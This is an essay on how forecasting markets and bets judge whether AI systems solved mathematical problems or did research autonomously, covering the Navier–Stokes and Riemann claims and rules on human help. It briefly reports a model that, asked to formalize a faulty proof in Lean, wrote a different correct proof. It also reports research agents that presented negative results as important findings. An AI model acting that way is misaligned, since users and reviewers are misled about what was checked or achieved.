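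The jump to 17 is largely due to OpenAI, which released over 700 proofs in October 2026 and solved many of the 68 problems at once. Those solutions may be just as good mathematically, but they weren't produced under Epoch's conditions. Anyone writing a question about "the number of FrontierMath Erdős problems solved by AI" would need to specify whether they count.

### Ninety percent of the work

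Floris van Doorn, who had resolved his 2024 IMO option to NO because AlphaProof took too long, also opened Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* The market uses a Wikipedia list of conjectures as of August 1, 2025, and requires a proof that most mathematicians accept. A human-AI collaboration probably won't count unless the AI did more than 90% of the work. The rules allow people to rewrite the AI's proof in clearer prose if it is essentially complete.

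Neither Problem 728 nor Problem 1196 is on the list, but both are useful tests of the rule. Van Doorn doesn't say what the 90% measures. If GPT-5.4 Pro had worked on Problem 1196 for one hour and experts had spent 40 hours checking and rewriting the proof, the AI's share would be about 2% if measured by time and nearly 100% if measured by ideas. Since he explicitly allows rewriting, he must mean something closer to ideas. By that measure, both solutions should pass, provided the experts on Problem 1196 didn't have to fill a serious gap.

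The paper on primitive sets also includes a result that probably wouldn't meet the 90% threshold. GPT-5.4 Pro helped with a new proof of another Erdős conjecture, Problem 164, but people contributed the chain of divisors and suggested two of the lemmas (intermediate results). Nobody can say whether the AI's share was 40% or 70%, but it would be hard to argue for 90%, so the threshold is still useful for rejecting cases like this one.

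In March 2026, van Doorn added two rules. Under the first, he may treat a proof as a collaboration if it depends on human work less than three months old, but older work doesn't count against the AI. Pomerance's paper was a decade old, so it wouldn't count against the AI on Problem 728. The second rule requires an AI to prove every part of a problem, or its strongest version, so a partial result like the ones in Google DeepMind's count of nine wouldn't resolve the market.

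The second rule works less well for counterexamples. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said that it was discovered using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which is on van Doorn's list, is roughly that a map built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind if it passes a certain test at every point. A three-dimensional counterexample disproves the general conjecture but leaves the two-dimensional case unsettled. The strongest version of a conjecture is the hardest to prove but the easiest to disprove, so a rule meant to be stricter could be easier for an AI to satisfy.

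"Discovered using" is also vague about who did the work. It could describe a model that found the formula from one prompt, or a mathematician who designed the search and had Claude run it. Anyone can check a formula, but van Doorn would need the transcript to estimate the AI's share. A copy of his market from April 18, 2026 shows traders giving a 29% chance of a success before 2027. The copy predates Alpöge's announcement and shows no ruling. A YES would settle every year on the market at once.

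### What the article says about the AI

Matthew Barnett's Manifold market, *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?*, relies on a journal article instead. The conjecture must come from one of three sources, including the Clay Mathematics Institute's list, which contains the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI claims to have solved. A peer-reviewed journal must publish the solution, which must not be retracted or refuted within six months. The article must also credit the AI with autonomously discovering the main breakthrough, and explain why the discovery was necessary, new and important. Barnett told traders that GPT-4 had written the question.

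Suppose that Problems 728 and 1196 were both on one of Barnett's lists, and that journals had published the papers about them. The paper on Problem 1196 would do well under his rule because it identifies which proofs came from autonomous runs, describes the earlier attempts, and explains why the new method worked better. Sothanaphan's paper is just as clear that an AI system solved Problem 728, but it also stresses how similar the proof is to earlier work. That similarity would make it hard to show, as Barnett requires, that the discovery had been a major challenge for human mathematicians. Because his rule requires originality as well as autonomy, it could exclude a proof that an AI had produced entirely on its own.

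Barnett also counts a result as a breakthrough only if it can be summarized in at most 5,000 words and 2,000 mathematical symbols, and a mathematician given that summary a few years earlier would probably have solved the conjecture within a year. This test seems meant to exclude enormous computer searches that teach us nothing. Traders noticed that a short counterexample might pass anyway. The Jacobian counterexample probably would if the formula is short enough, because a mathematician could have checked it, even if the AI had found it by blind search.

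The rule's main weakness is that authors decide how to describe the AI's role. Referees check whether a proof is correct, but they don't normally investigate who typed what into a chatbot. A company has reasons to exaggerate its model's independence, and a mathematician may have reasons to play it down. Even an honest author might omit the statements about necessity and impact that Barnett asks for, because journals don't require them.

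The market stood at 76% in the copy from April 16, 2025, which shows no ruling on any claimed solution. One trader thought there was at least a 90% chance that an AI would completely solve an important conjecture on its own. But he thought the chance of a YES might be as low as 40% because of the conditions on how the article must describe the solution.

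## The Navier–Stokes proof and questions that require independent work

Barnett's market could also resolve on one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each solution. Grigori Perelman solved the Poincaré conjecture, the first to be solved. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a second, the Navier–Stokes problem. Several forecasting questions ask whether an AI will solve one of these problems, and most require the AI to work independently or without new human ideas. OpenAI described its staff's part in some detail, so we can test those requirements against a real case.

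### The problem and the claim

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with velocity *u*, pressure *p*, viscosity *ν* and outside force *f*, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves, and the term with *ν* is friction, which tends to smooth the motion. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a blowup or singularity. Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

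Clay's official description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and a solver can win by proving any one of them. In statements A and B, smooth flows with no outside force last forever. In C and D, a flow can break down under a smooth force. A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern a space that repeats.

The force has to be smooth because the problem would otherwise be easy. Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the equations, and call whatever is left over *f*, but that *f* will normally become infinite too. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to establish C and D with a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster while its energy stays finite. Near the singularity, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become huge, but they cancel closely enough to leave a smooth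 force.

OpenAI used an unreleased model that it considers significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean.

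Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Even $3 million would be 10,000 times the $300 that Epoch AI allowed for each attempt at an Erdős conjecture. The Manifold markets on the Millennium problems don't limit spending, so the cost doesn't affect how they resolve.

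### What the Lean check establishes

As with AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions, a successful Lean check confirms only the formal statement, so people still have to check that it means the same as Clay's statement of the problem. They also have to check the written paper, because a model asked to translate a proof into Lean can write a different proof instead.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) demonstrates this with the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Astra replaced this with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so its Lean proof was correct and passed, even though the user's proof that it supposedly confirmed was wrong.

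They found mismatches in OpenAI's proof as well. One step in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean code needs *m* + 5 and reaches its bound by a different argument. This gap may be harmless, since the functions have derivatives of every order, but it means the Lean check doesn't verify the paper's proof. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

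The difference matters for forecasting questions that require peer review, because journals normally review papers written for people. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) completes a readable two-part account of OpenAI's proof and claims no original contribution. If a journal published this account instead of OpenAI's paper, a resolver would have to decide whether that counted as publishing the AI's proof.

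*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) uses OpenAI's result to construct a blowup solution near every smooth solution. This shows that other mathematicians take OpenAI's proof seriously, but it isn't an independent check, because the paper's theorem depends on OpenAI's.

Some experts are dissatisfied with the force. Scientific American considers the Clay problem solved "as written", but notes that many experts imagine it without a force. Nobody can simply delete the force from OpenAI's construction, because Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that the force can't be zero throughout a region around the singularity.

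A forecasting question about "a Millennium Prize Problem" should be resolved by the official text, under which a proof of statement C clearly qualifies. The same principle would count against OpenAI's unpublished Yang–Mills proof, announced in October. OpenAI claims to have shown that the theory exists, but the Millennium problem also requires proof of a "mass gap".

### Choosing the target and directing the agents

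OpenAI began work on September 1, after its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They later realized the rumor was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee who had presented the Jacobian counterexample. Buckmaster and Alpöge had actually solved a related problem.

The rumor gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars on problems it might not otherwise have attempted. That isn't mathematical help, unless the rumor also revealed which method had worked. OpenAI says it tried all the open Millennium problems, and that separate groups of agents worked on proving and disproving smoothness for Navier–Stokes. If so, its staff didn't start by assuming that the solution would involve an external force.

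They did make several decisions along the way:

- The staff also gave the agents easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a blowup with no outside force.
- OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising Millennium problem. It moved agents there from the others and gave them the Euler solution.
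- When a further-trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.
- The staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

OpenAI says the later prompts drew on the agents' own results, which suggests that no employee contributed a mathematical idea. But research also includes choosing a simpler problem to solve first and noticing which unfinished ideas deserve more work. A doctoral student whose adviser did both would have received real help, even if the student wrote the whole proof.

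How much help this was depends on who judged the ideas. If Codex picked them out after a general instruction, the scaffold made the choice, but if a mathematician read the drafts and told Codex what to keep, the help was closer to the hints that Lovre rejected in the IMO market. A resolver would need to see the prompts to tell which happened, and OpenAI says it offered to show them to Buckmaster and Alpöge.

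The run resembles Gemini's first Pokémon win, which Sketchy rejected because Zhang had changed the scaffold as problems arose. Zhang could restart the game with a fixed scaffold, but OpenAI can't easily repeat its run because the solution is now public. OpenAI would need a model trained only on older data, with no access to recent papers, and outsiders would have trouble verifying either condition.

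### Published work as help

According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's agents, like Buckmaster and Alpöge, relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed. Martínez-Zoroa introduced the method in his 2021 dissertation. It builds a solution from infinitely many layers, each with no singularities and a smooth force. Together, the layers produce a blowup, but their combined force can become rough.

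By 2023, the two had used the method to prove a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. They later extended it, with Fan Zheng, to Navier–Stokes equations with weakened viscosity, according to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026). To prove statement C, someone still had to restore the full viscosity and make the force smooth.

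I don't think published work should count as help in a question about independence. Every mathematician starts from it, so the fair comparison is with a human expert who has access to the same literature. The Clay Institute seems to have taken this view of the Poincaré conjecture. It offered the prize to Perelman but not to Richard Hamilton, whose work Perelman considered important to his success. Perelman turned the money down partly for that reason, according to ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*.

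A success is less impressive when it builds on published work. The agents finished a program that two people had spent years developing, which is weaker evidence of originality than inventing it would have been. A question writer who cares about originality has to ask for it explicitly, as Barnett did.

It would also matter if someone had told the agents to use this method. OpenAI says it suggested versions of the problem but doesn't mention suggesting a method. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found the papers themselves. Under van Doorn's three-month rule for his market on mathematical conjectures, the older papers wouldn't matter either way.

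### Were unpublished drafts involved?

Buckmaster and Alpöge's work was recent enough for that rule to matter. By August 22, two weeks before OpenAI's agents finished, they had a Lean-verified proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had been putting their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and says he got no answer. He said that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

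OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release and had accessed "no specific user data" to solve the problem. But it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

The next evening, OpenAI went further and told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The company has also said that an internal investigation confirmed this.

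The second statement is firmer but narrower, and OpenAI was investigating itself. It covers only Buckmaster's prompts over two months, including August, when the pair got their Euler proof. The earlier admission covered both men's use of any OpenAI product, and they had been working together for about a year.

OpenAI argues that its proofs differ significantly from theirs, and its Euler result does differ, since it needs no force. According to Live Science, Buckmaster disputes that the approaches are different, so the question of influence remains contested.

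If the drafts reached the model through training, a rule against help during the run wouldn't apply, because nobody would have told the agents anything during the run. A rule against new human insights might apply, but a resolver would then have to decide how much of the borrowed insight was human, since a language model generated at least the first version of the pair's Euler proof.

The two sides also disagree about private talks over credit. Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his work but has apologized for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. This dispute doesn't affect how the AI found its proof, but it could affect a question that depends on who gets credit.

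### How the questions are worded

Metaculus has two relevant questions. The older one, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020, number 4923), doesn't mention independence in its title. The newer one, *When will an AI system, operating independently* (Metaculus, 2024, number 28536), is about when an AI will settle one of these problems or show that it is undecidable, and is much stricter. Its full title also requires the AI to have its proof or disproof "published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal".

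On Manifold, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* have the same criteria apart from the deadline. They require either a peer-reviewed paper in a recognized journal or "an officially accepted CMI submission" (CMI is the Clay institute). This must demonstrate that an AI generated the proof and that it "fully resolves" one of the problems. On autonomy, the criteria include these rules:

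- People may "design, train, fine‑tune or prompt the model".
- "[T]he complete logical argument must be produced autonomously by the AI".
- People may help only by building the architecture, choosing "publicly available training data" and checking the formatting.
- "[N]o new mathematical insights may be added by people".

The first and third rules conflict, because one allows prompting and the other leaves it off its list. The mention of public training data is also a problem. OpenAI's admission about de-identified user data means its model may have learned from private material, and a strict resolver could reject the proof for that reason even if the data had nothing to do with fluids. That reading would exclude any model trained on private data, which the creator probably didn't intend.

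In the comments on the 2035 market, someone asked what would happen if an AI played a major role but a human got the prize. The reply was "A human cannot provide any part of the solution," though it isn't clear whether the market's creator wrote it. This reply supports reading the rules as banning human mathematics but allowing ordinary prompting.

Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires the AI to be "credited as the principal solver", not merely as a tool that assisted mathematicians. The solution must appear in a reputable peer-reviewed journal and be generally accepted, but Clay doesn't have to recognize it. This is the easiest of the Manifold wordings to apply, because it allows some human help and requires judging only who did most of the work.

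The table shows how the main clauses apply to OpenAI's proof as of early December 2026. All the answers are inferences from the wording and from what the company has disclosed, not rulings by a resolver.

| Clause | Question | Inferred status |
|---|---|---|
| Solved "by AI" | Next problem (4923) | Met, on OpenAI's account |
| "operating independently" | Independent AI (28536) | Open: staff directed the run but apparently supplied no mathematics |
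| AI produces the complete argument | Before 2030 and 2035 | Met, on OpenAI's account |
| No new human insights | Before 2030 and 2035 | Probably met, but contested |
| Help limited to architecture, public training data and formatting | Before 2030 and 2035 | Fails if read literally |
| AI is the "principal solver" | Before 2032 | Probably met |
| "fully resolves" a problem | Before 2030 and 2035 | Met through statement C, if the proof holds up |
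| Peer-reviewed publication | Independent AI; before 2032; one route for 2030 and 2035 | No journal publication known |
| General acceptance | Before 2032 | Open |
| "officially accepted CMI submission" | Other route for 2030 and 2035 | Impossible if read literally |

The hardest clause to interpret is "operating independently". OpenAI's account satisfies it if it means that no person contributed mathematics, but not if it means that nobody managed the AI during the attempt, because staff redirected agents and replaced the model partway through. I lean towards the second reading, since "operating" describes how the system ran, not just who wrote the proof. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper acknowledges "mathematicians and AI models working together", which also makes a YES harder to defend.

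It is unconfirmed whether any of the five questions has resolved since September. The last known forecasts all predate the proof. In November 2025, isinlor's question stood at 38%, and the median date for an independent AI was June 2035. The Manifold markets stood at 31% for 2030 in July 2025, 39% for 2032 in May 2025, and 50% for 2035 in February 2026. Forecasters on another Metaculus question had expected any solution to take much longer. In November 2025, their median date for the next Millennium problem to be solved was September 2031, and they gave a 25% chance that it would be solved before October 2028.

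A trader can now believe that OpenAI's proof is correct and still be unsure how to bet. Suppose she gives an 85% chance that a journal publishes it before 2030 and, if it is published, a 60% chance that the question's creator accepts the AI's work as autonomous. Her probability of YES based on this proof is then 0.85 × 0.60 = 51%.

### Journals and Clay as verifiers

Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that on September 11 Clay said the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay was giving a cautious opinion about the mathematics, not officially accepting the solution.

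The Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't accept direct submissions, so nobody can produce the "accepted CMI submission" that two of the Manifold markets mention. Before Clay considers a solution, a qualifying outlet must have published it, at least two years must have passed, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The natural fix is to count a Clay prize as acceptance, but for the market with a deadline of January 1, 2030, the solution would then have to be published by the start of 2028 for Clay even to start considering it in time.

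This makes Clay's route almost redundant. A solution that reaches Clay's review will usually have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal at least two years earlier, which should already have satisfied the markets' other route. OpenAI also says it doesn't intend to claim the prize, and it is unclear whether Clay would formally award it without a claimant.

Neither journals nor the Clay Mathematics Institute are set up to verify that an AI worked alone, which in this case could mean reading millions of messages between agents. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Clay's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the prize rules come from "a pre-AI era". Clay's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives it sole authority to interpret or change those rules. A market that relies on a Clay prize therefore also depends on Clay's future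 policy about AI, and Clay could recognize a solution without deciding how much of it was the AI's own work.

Bridson was talking about the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the organizations that maintain Lean and support its mathematics library certified the formal statement and the proof. As of early December, Clay hadn't decided whether to award the prize.

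OpenAI's proof had not been verified as confidently as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report. But the human contribution to the Riemann proof is much clearer. Alpöge says he directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. It would therefore be hard to count the proof as the work of an AI "operating independently", even though Claude often "outpaced" him.

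This could also affect isinlor's question about the "next" problem. By announcement date, Navier–Stokes came first, and the answer is probably YES. If a resolver waits for independent verification, the Riemann hypothesis may come first, and the resolver would have to decide whether a mathematician working with Claude counts as "AI". Dating a solution by when it was produced seems more sensible, because later checks only confirm that it was correct.

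## Bets on autonomous research decided by judges

Some bettors have agreed to appoint judges to investigate how independently an AI worked, something journals and the Clay Mathematics Institute don't normally do. On Manifold, a user called CrypticQccZ has a $1,000 bet with Geby Jaff, the founder of Archivara, on whether AI research will be mostly autonomous. Three judges will review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026. Jaff wins if they decide that AI agents did at least 10 of them with almost no human direction.

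### Fewer than ten instructions

CrypticQccZ set out the full test in the Manifold question *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* A paper passes if the researchers mainly gave an agent "a single high-level research goal" and the agent then reviewed the literature, formed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, wrote and debugged the code, analyzed the results and wrote them up. People may step in only to approve the work, reject it or "minimally redirect" it at natural checkpoints.

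The description's "key test" is whether the human's hands-on contribution would fit into "fewer than 10 short natural-language instructions" for the entire project. In CrypticQccZ's example of a pass, a researcher asks for a study of how a certain type of model scales on coding tasks and walks away. Hours later the agent returns with results and a draft, the researcher says "also try it on math", and the agent continues. A paper fails if the researcher kept catching errors and redesigning experiments, even if the agent did 80% of the typing.

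Counting instructions is easier than estimating the AI's share of the ideas, which van Doorn's 90% rule for mathematical conjectures seems to require. But a short instruction can help a lot. For example, "Your test set overlaps with your training set" could rescue a paper, and an agent that received nine remarks of that quality would have had excellent supervision. The judges could still fail such a paper, because the rules exclude humans who make "substantive intellectual decisions at each step". They would find it harder to rule on a paper if a researcher made one such decision at one checkpoint.

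Approval and rejection can also be a form of help. Suppose a researcher has an agent write 30 papers on the same question, rejects 29 and publishes the best. The paper doesn't count as unassisted if each rejection is treated as an instruction, but it easily does if only her opening prompt is, even though she, not the agent, recognized which paper was good.

### Choosing the papers and counting the votes

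The description doesn't define the "top 20". Papers a few weeks old have few citations to rank them by, and a ranking by online attention might favor a paper because an AI wrote it. Conference decisions are noisy. The NeurIPS machine learning conference twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

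"Published in December" is ambiguous too. Researchers submit papers to NeurIPS months before the December conference, so a list drawn from its proceedings would mostly show how people worked in the spring. By autumn they had better models, and a list of new preprints would show how they worked then.

The description also doesn't explain how to combine the judges' votes. Suppose a paper passes when two of the three judges approve it. Ten papers need only 20 approvals in total, so all ten could pass even if no judge approved more than seven. But if each judge counted only the papers they approved themselves and then voted on the bet, all three would vote NO. Conversely, if one judge approved papers 1 to 10, another approved papers 11 to 20, and the third approved none, two judges would vote YES although no paper had majority support.

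In a copy from March 24, 2026, the market stood at 11%, with one judge named, SemioticRivalry, and the other two listed as "TBD". CrypticQccZ was betting on NO and trading in the market, but promised to resolve it according to the judges' votes. Using judges is better than letting a bettor decide, if the bettors can agree on a full panel. Agreeing would be easiest before the December papers appear, because afterwards each side can guess which judges and which list would favor it. The names of the remaining judges and any ruling are unconfirmed.

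### What people selected for Sakana's workshop paper

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), a paper from the Tokyo company Sakana AI by Yamada, Lange and colleagues, shows how much judges would need to know. It describes a system that proposes research ideas, tests them and writes papers. With the organizers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another major machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as arranged.

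The abstract calls the three manuscripts "fully autonomous". The body of the paper describes several human choices:

- The team gave the system the workshop's theme, and it proposed about 20 ideas.
- They changed the prompt to encourage applied topics and got about 20 more.
- They picked three ideas from the combined list, based on how well they fit the theme and how interesting they seemed.
- The system ran each idea several times, and the team picked the best manuscript for each after inspecting its coherence and scientific quality.

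Nobody edited the code, results or text, so the accepted paper seems to involve at most four human decisions, well below CrypticQccZ's limit. Yamada and colleagues compare themselves to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review. That's a fair comparison, but such a professor contributes judgment that the students may lack.

The human role looks somewhat larger in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), where Yamada, Lange and colleagues say they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage". Their stated criteria were fit with the topic, correct formatting, and whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Checking an implementation is a substantial part of research, and the 2025 paper doesn't list it among the reasons for selecting a manuscript. A judge who had read only the 2025 paper might have counted fewer human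 contributions than one who had read both.

The team argues that without filtering, the system would have produced the same papers and others, at a higher total cost. This is true, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so on average about two of three ordinary papers would have been accepted, while only one of Sakana's three selected papers was. The team also found that about 57% of the accepted paper's test data overlapped with its training data, which the workshop's reviewers don't seem to have noticed. They concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, so none would have been likely to make a list of the top 20.

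Most papers contain much less information about who did what. The judges could write to the researchers, but even honest people may forget how often they corrected an agent, or may describe the same correction differently. METR (2026) raised a similar problem in its review of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey about the company's use of AI. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its size and framing, and partly because earlier research had found that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Complete logs would be better evidence, but CrypticQccZ's rules don't require them or specify how to treat a paper without them.

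### Agents that worked alone and failed

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do this kind of research with little help. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data it was designed to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

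The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, abandoned the ambitious ones within ten hours after small or artificial tests, and presented the negative results as important findings. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

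People intervened three times, to repair a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by 24 hours, and ask for a more readable draft. They never told the agents how to answer the research question, so both papers would probably pass CrypticQccZ's test. The limit on instructions doesn't address quality, so only the "top 20" requirement excludes bad papers.

The failures also suggest how a supervisor could use nine instructions well. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents mainly lacked judgment about what was worth publishing and when to start over. A supervisor could have pointed out that their datasets were too small and told them to return to their first idea. That would have taken only one or two instructions, though nobody tested whether it would have been enough. If it worked, the paper could satisfy the key test even though a person had supplied the judgment the agents lacked.

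The study covered only two research questions, and its reviewers were coauthors who had already answered those questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. But the agents never recommended acceptance when they reviewed their own work either, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. The results are weaker evidence about the papers of December 2026, which could be produced with newer models.

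Even people in the field find such results difficult to predict. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but they didn't.

### Marcus and Brundage

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published the terms of a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

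At those odds, an ordinary gambler in Brundage's position would need to be at least 91% confident (20,000/22,000) to break even. But both men pledged to donate their amounts whoever wins, so they are betting over who picks the charities. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, far below what the odds would suggest.

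Three of the tasks require "little or no human involvement":

- writing Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction
- writing Oscar-caliber screenplays
- making "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries"

The other seven include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game, writing legal briefs, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. One of them, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, explicitly allows interaction with a non-expert user. Even if AI managed all seven, Brundage would need one of the three tasks that limit human involvement, so the meaning of "little" could decide the bet.

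The terms give some guidance on effort but don't define "little". Marcus and Brundage suggest about $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks of work per task as a modest amount. Ten person-weeks is around 400 hours, long enough for someone to plan a screenplay scene by scene. The sensible reading is that people may spend that time adapting the system to the task but may not supply the plot. The bettors don't say this, though, and leave the decision to a panel with "broad discretion". The terms don't name the judges, whom the bettors will choose by mutual agreement. The panel may consult anyone and take months to decide.

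OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, described earlier, would make a good test case. The judges would have to decide whether "Nobel-caliber" covers mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, and whether redirecting groups of agents during the run counts as little involvement. The reported cost of several million dollars also exceeds the guide amount, though that amount is only an example of a modest cost.

Marcus and Brundage want to know whether the tasks are technically feasible, and don't want to exclude one merely because nobody has tried it. Their judges could therefore arrange a demonstration, give a system its instructions and watch what happens, which gives Brundage's side an advantage that Jaff's lacks. The proposed test for the mathematical task uses 20 papers and requires a perfect score. CrypticQccZ's judges, by contrast, have to reconstruct how other people produced papers that are already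 finished.

In a Manifold market on when AI will surpass people at AI research, one trader thought requiring brainstorming was pointless and suggested judging AIs by their output. Another sold their position because the criteria were subjective. If a panel judged only the output, it wouldn't have to read logs, but "Pulitzer-caliber" would be just as subjective, and a human could supply the best ideas.

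### When the developer writes the definition

Laboratories also measure autonomy in their own research, and a question writer might prefer to use their figures instead of appointing judges. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had reached this goal. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

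That's a reasonable description of an intern, since human interns also work under direction. But if a forecasting question had only repeated Altman's phrase, its resolver would have had to rely on a definition that OpenAI published in the same post where it declared success.

OpenAI also reports that over half of the 4–8 hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have succeeded without intervention at fewer than 30%. A software classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It found that agents need more steering as tasks get harder, so help was presumably at least as common on tasks lasting several days. A question about an "intern" under OpenAI's definition would resolve YES, but one that required the agent to finish such tasks reliably on its own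 might well resolve NO.

Anthropic's measure separates degrees of autonomy more clearly. It rates the company's research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based its measurement on Slack messages and other internal records. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the definitions and the results for August 2026.

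| Developer's term | Human role under the definition | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "research intern" | Directs well-defined tasks | Goal reached by September 6, 2026 |
| Anthropic: "collaborates" (AL3) | Closely directs large chunks of work | Over 90% of work at this level or higher |
| Anthropic: "leads" (AL4) | Gives a high-level prompt and supervises | 26% of work |
| Anthropic: fully autonomous (AL5) | None | No measured area |

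The same month of work at Anthropic could therefore support opposite answers. If "mostly done by AI" means AL3 or above, the share is over 90% and the answer is YES. The answer is NO if it means AL4, where the share is 26%, or AL5, where it is zero.

The index measures shares of work and the bet counts whole papers, so they can give different results even though Anthropic's "leads" sounds very close to CrypticQccZ's test. In both, a person gives a high-level goal and then supervises. Suppose four projects each consist of four equal tasks. Claude's share is 25% whether it leads one task in every project, and so no whole project, or all four tasks in one project and none in the others. Jaff could therefore lose badly even if the index rose well above 50%.

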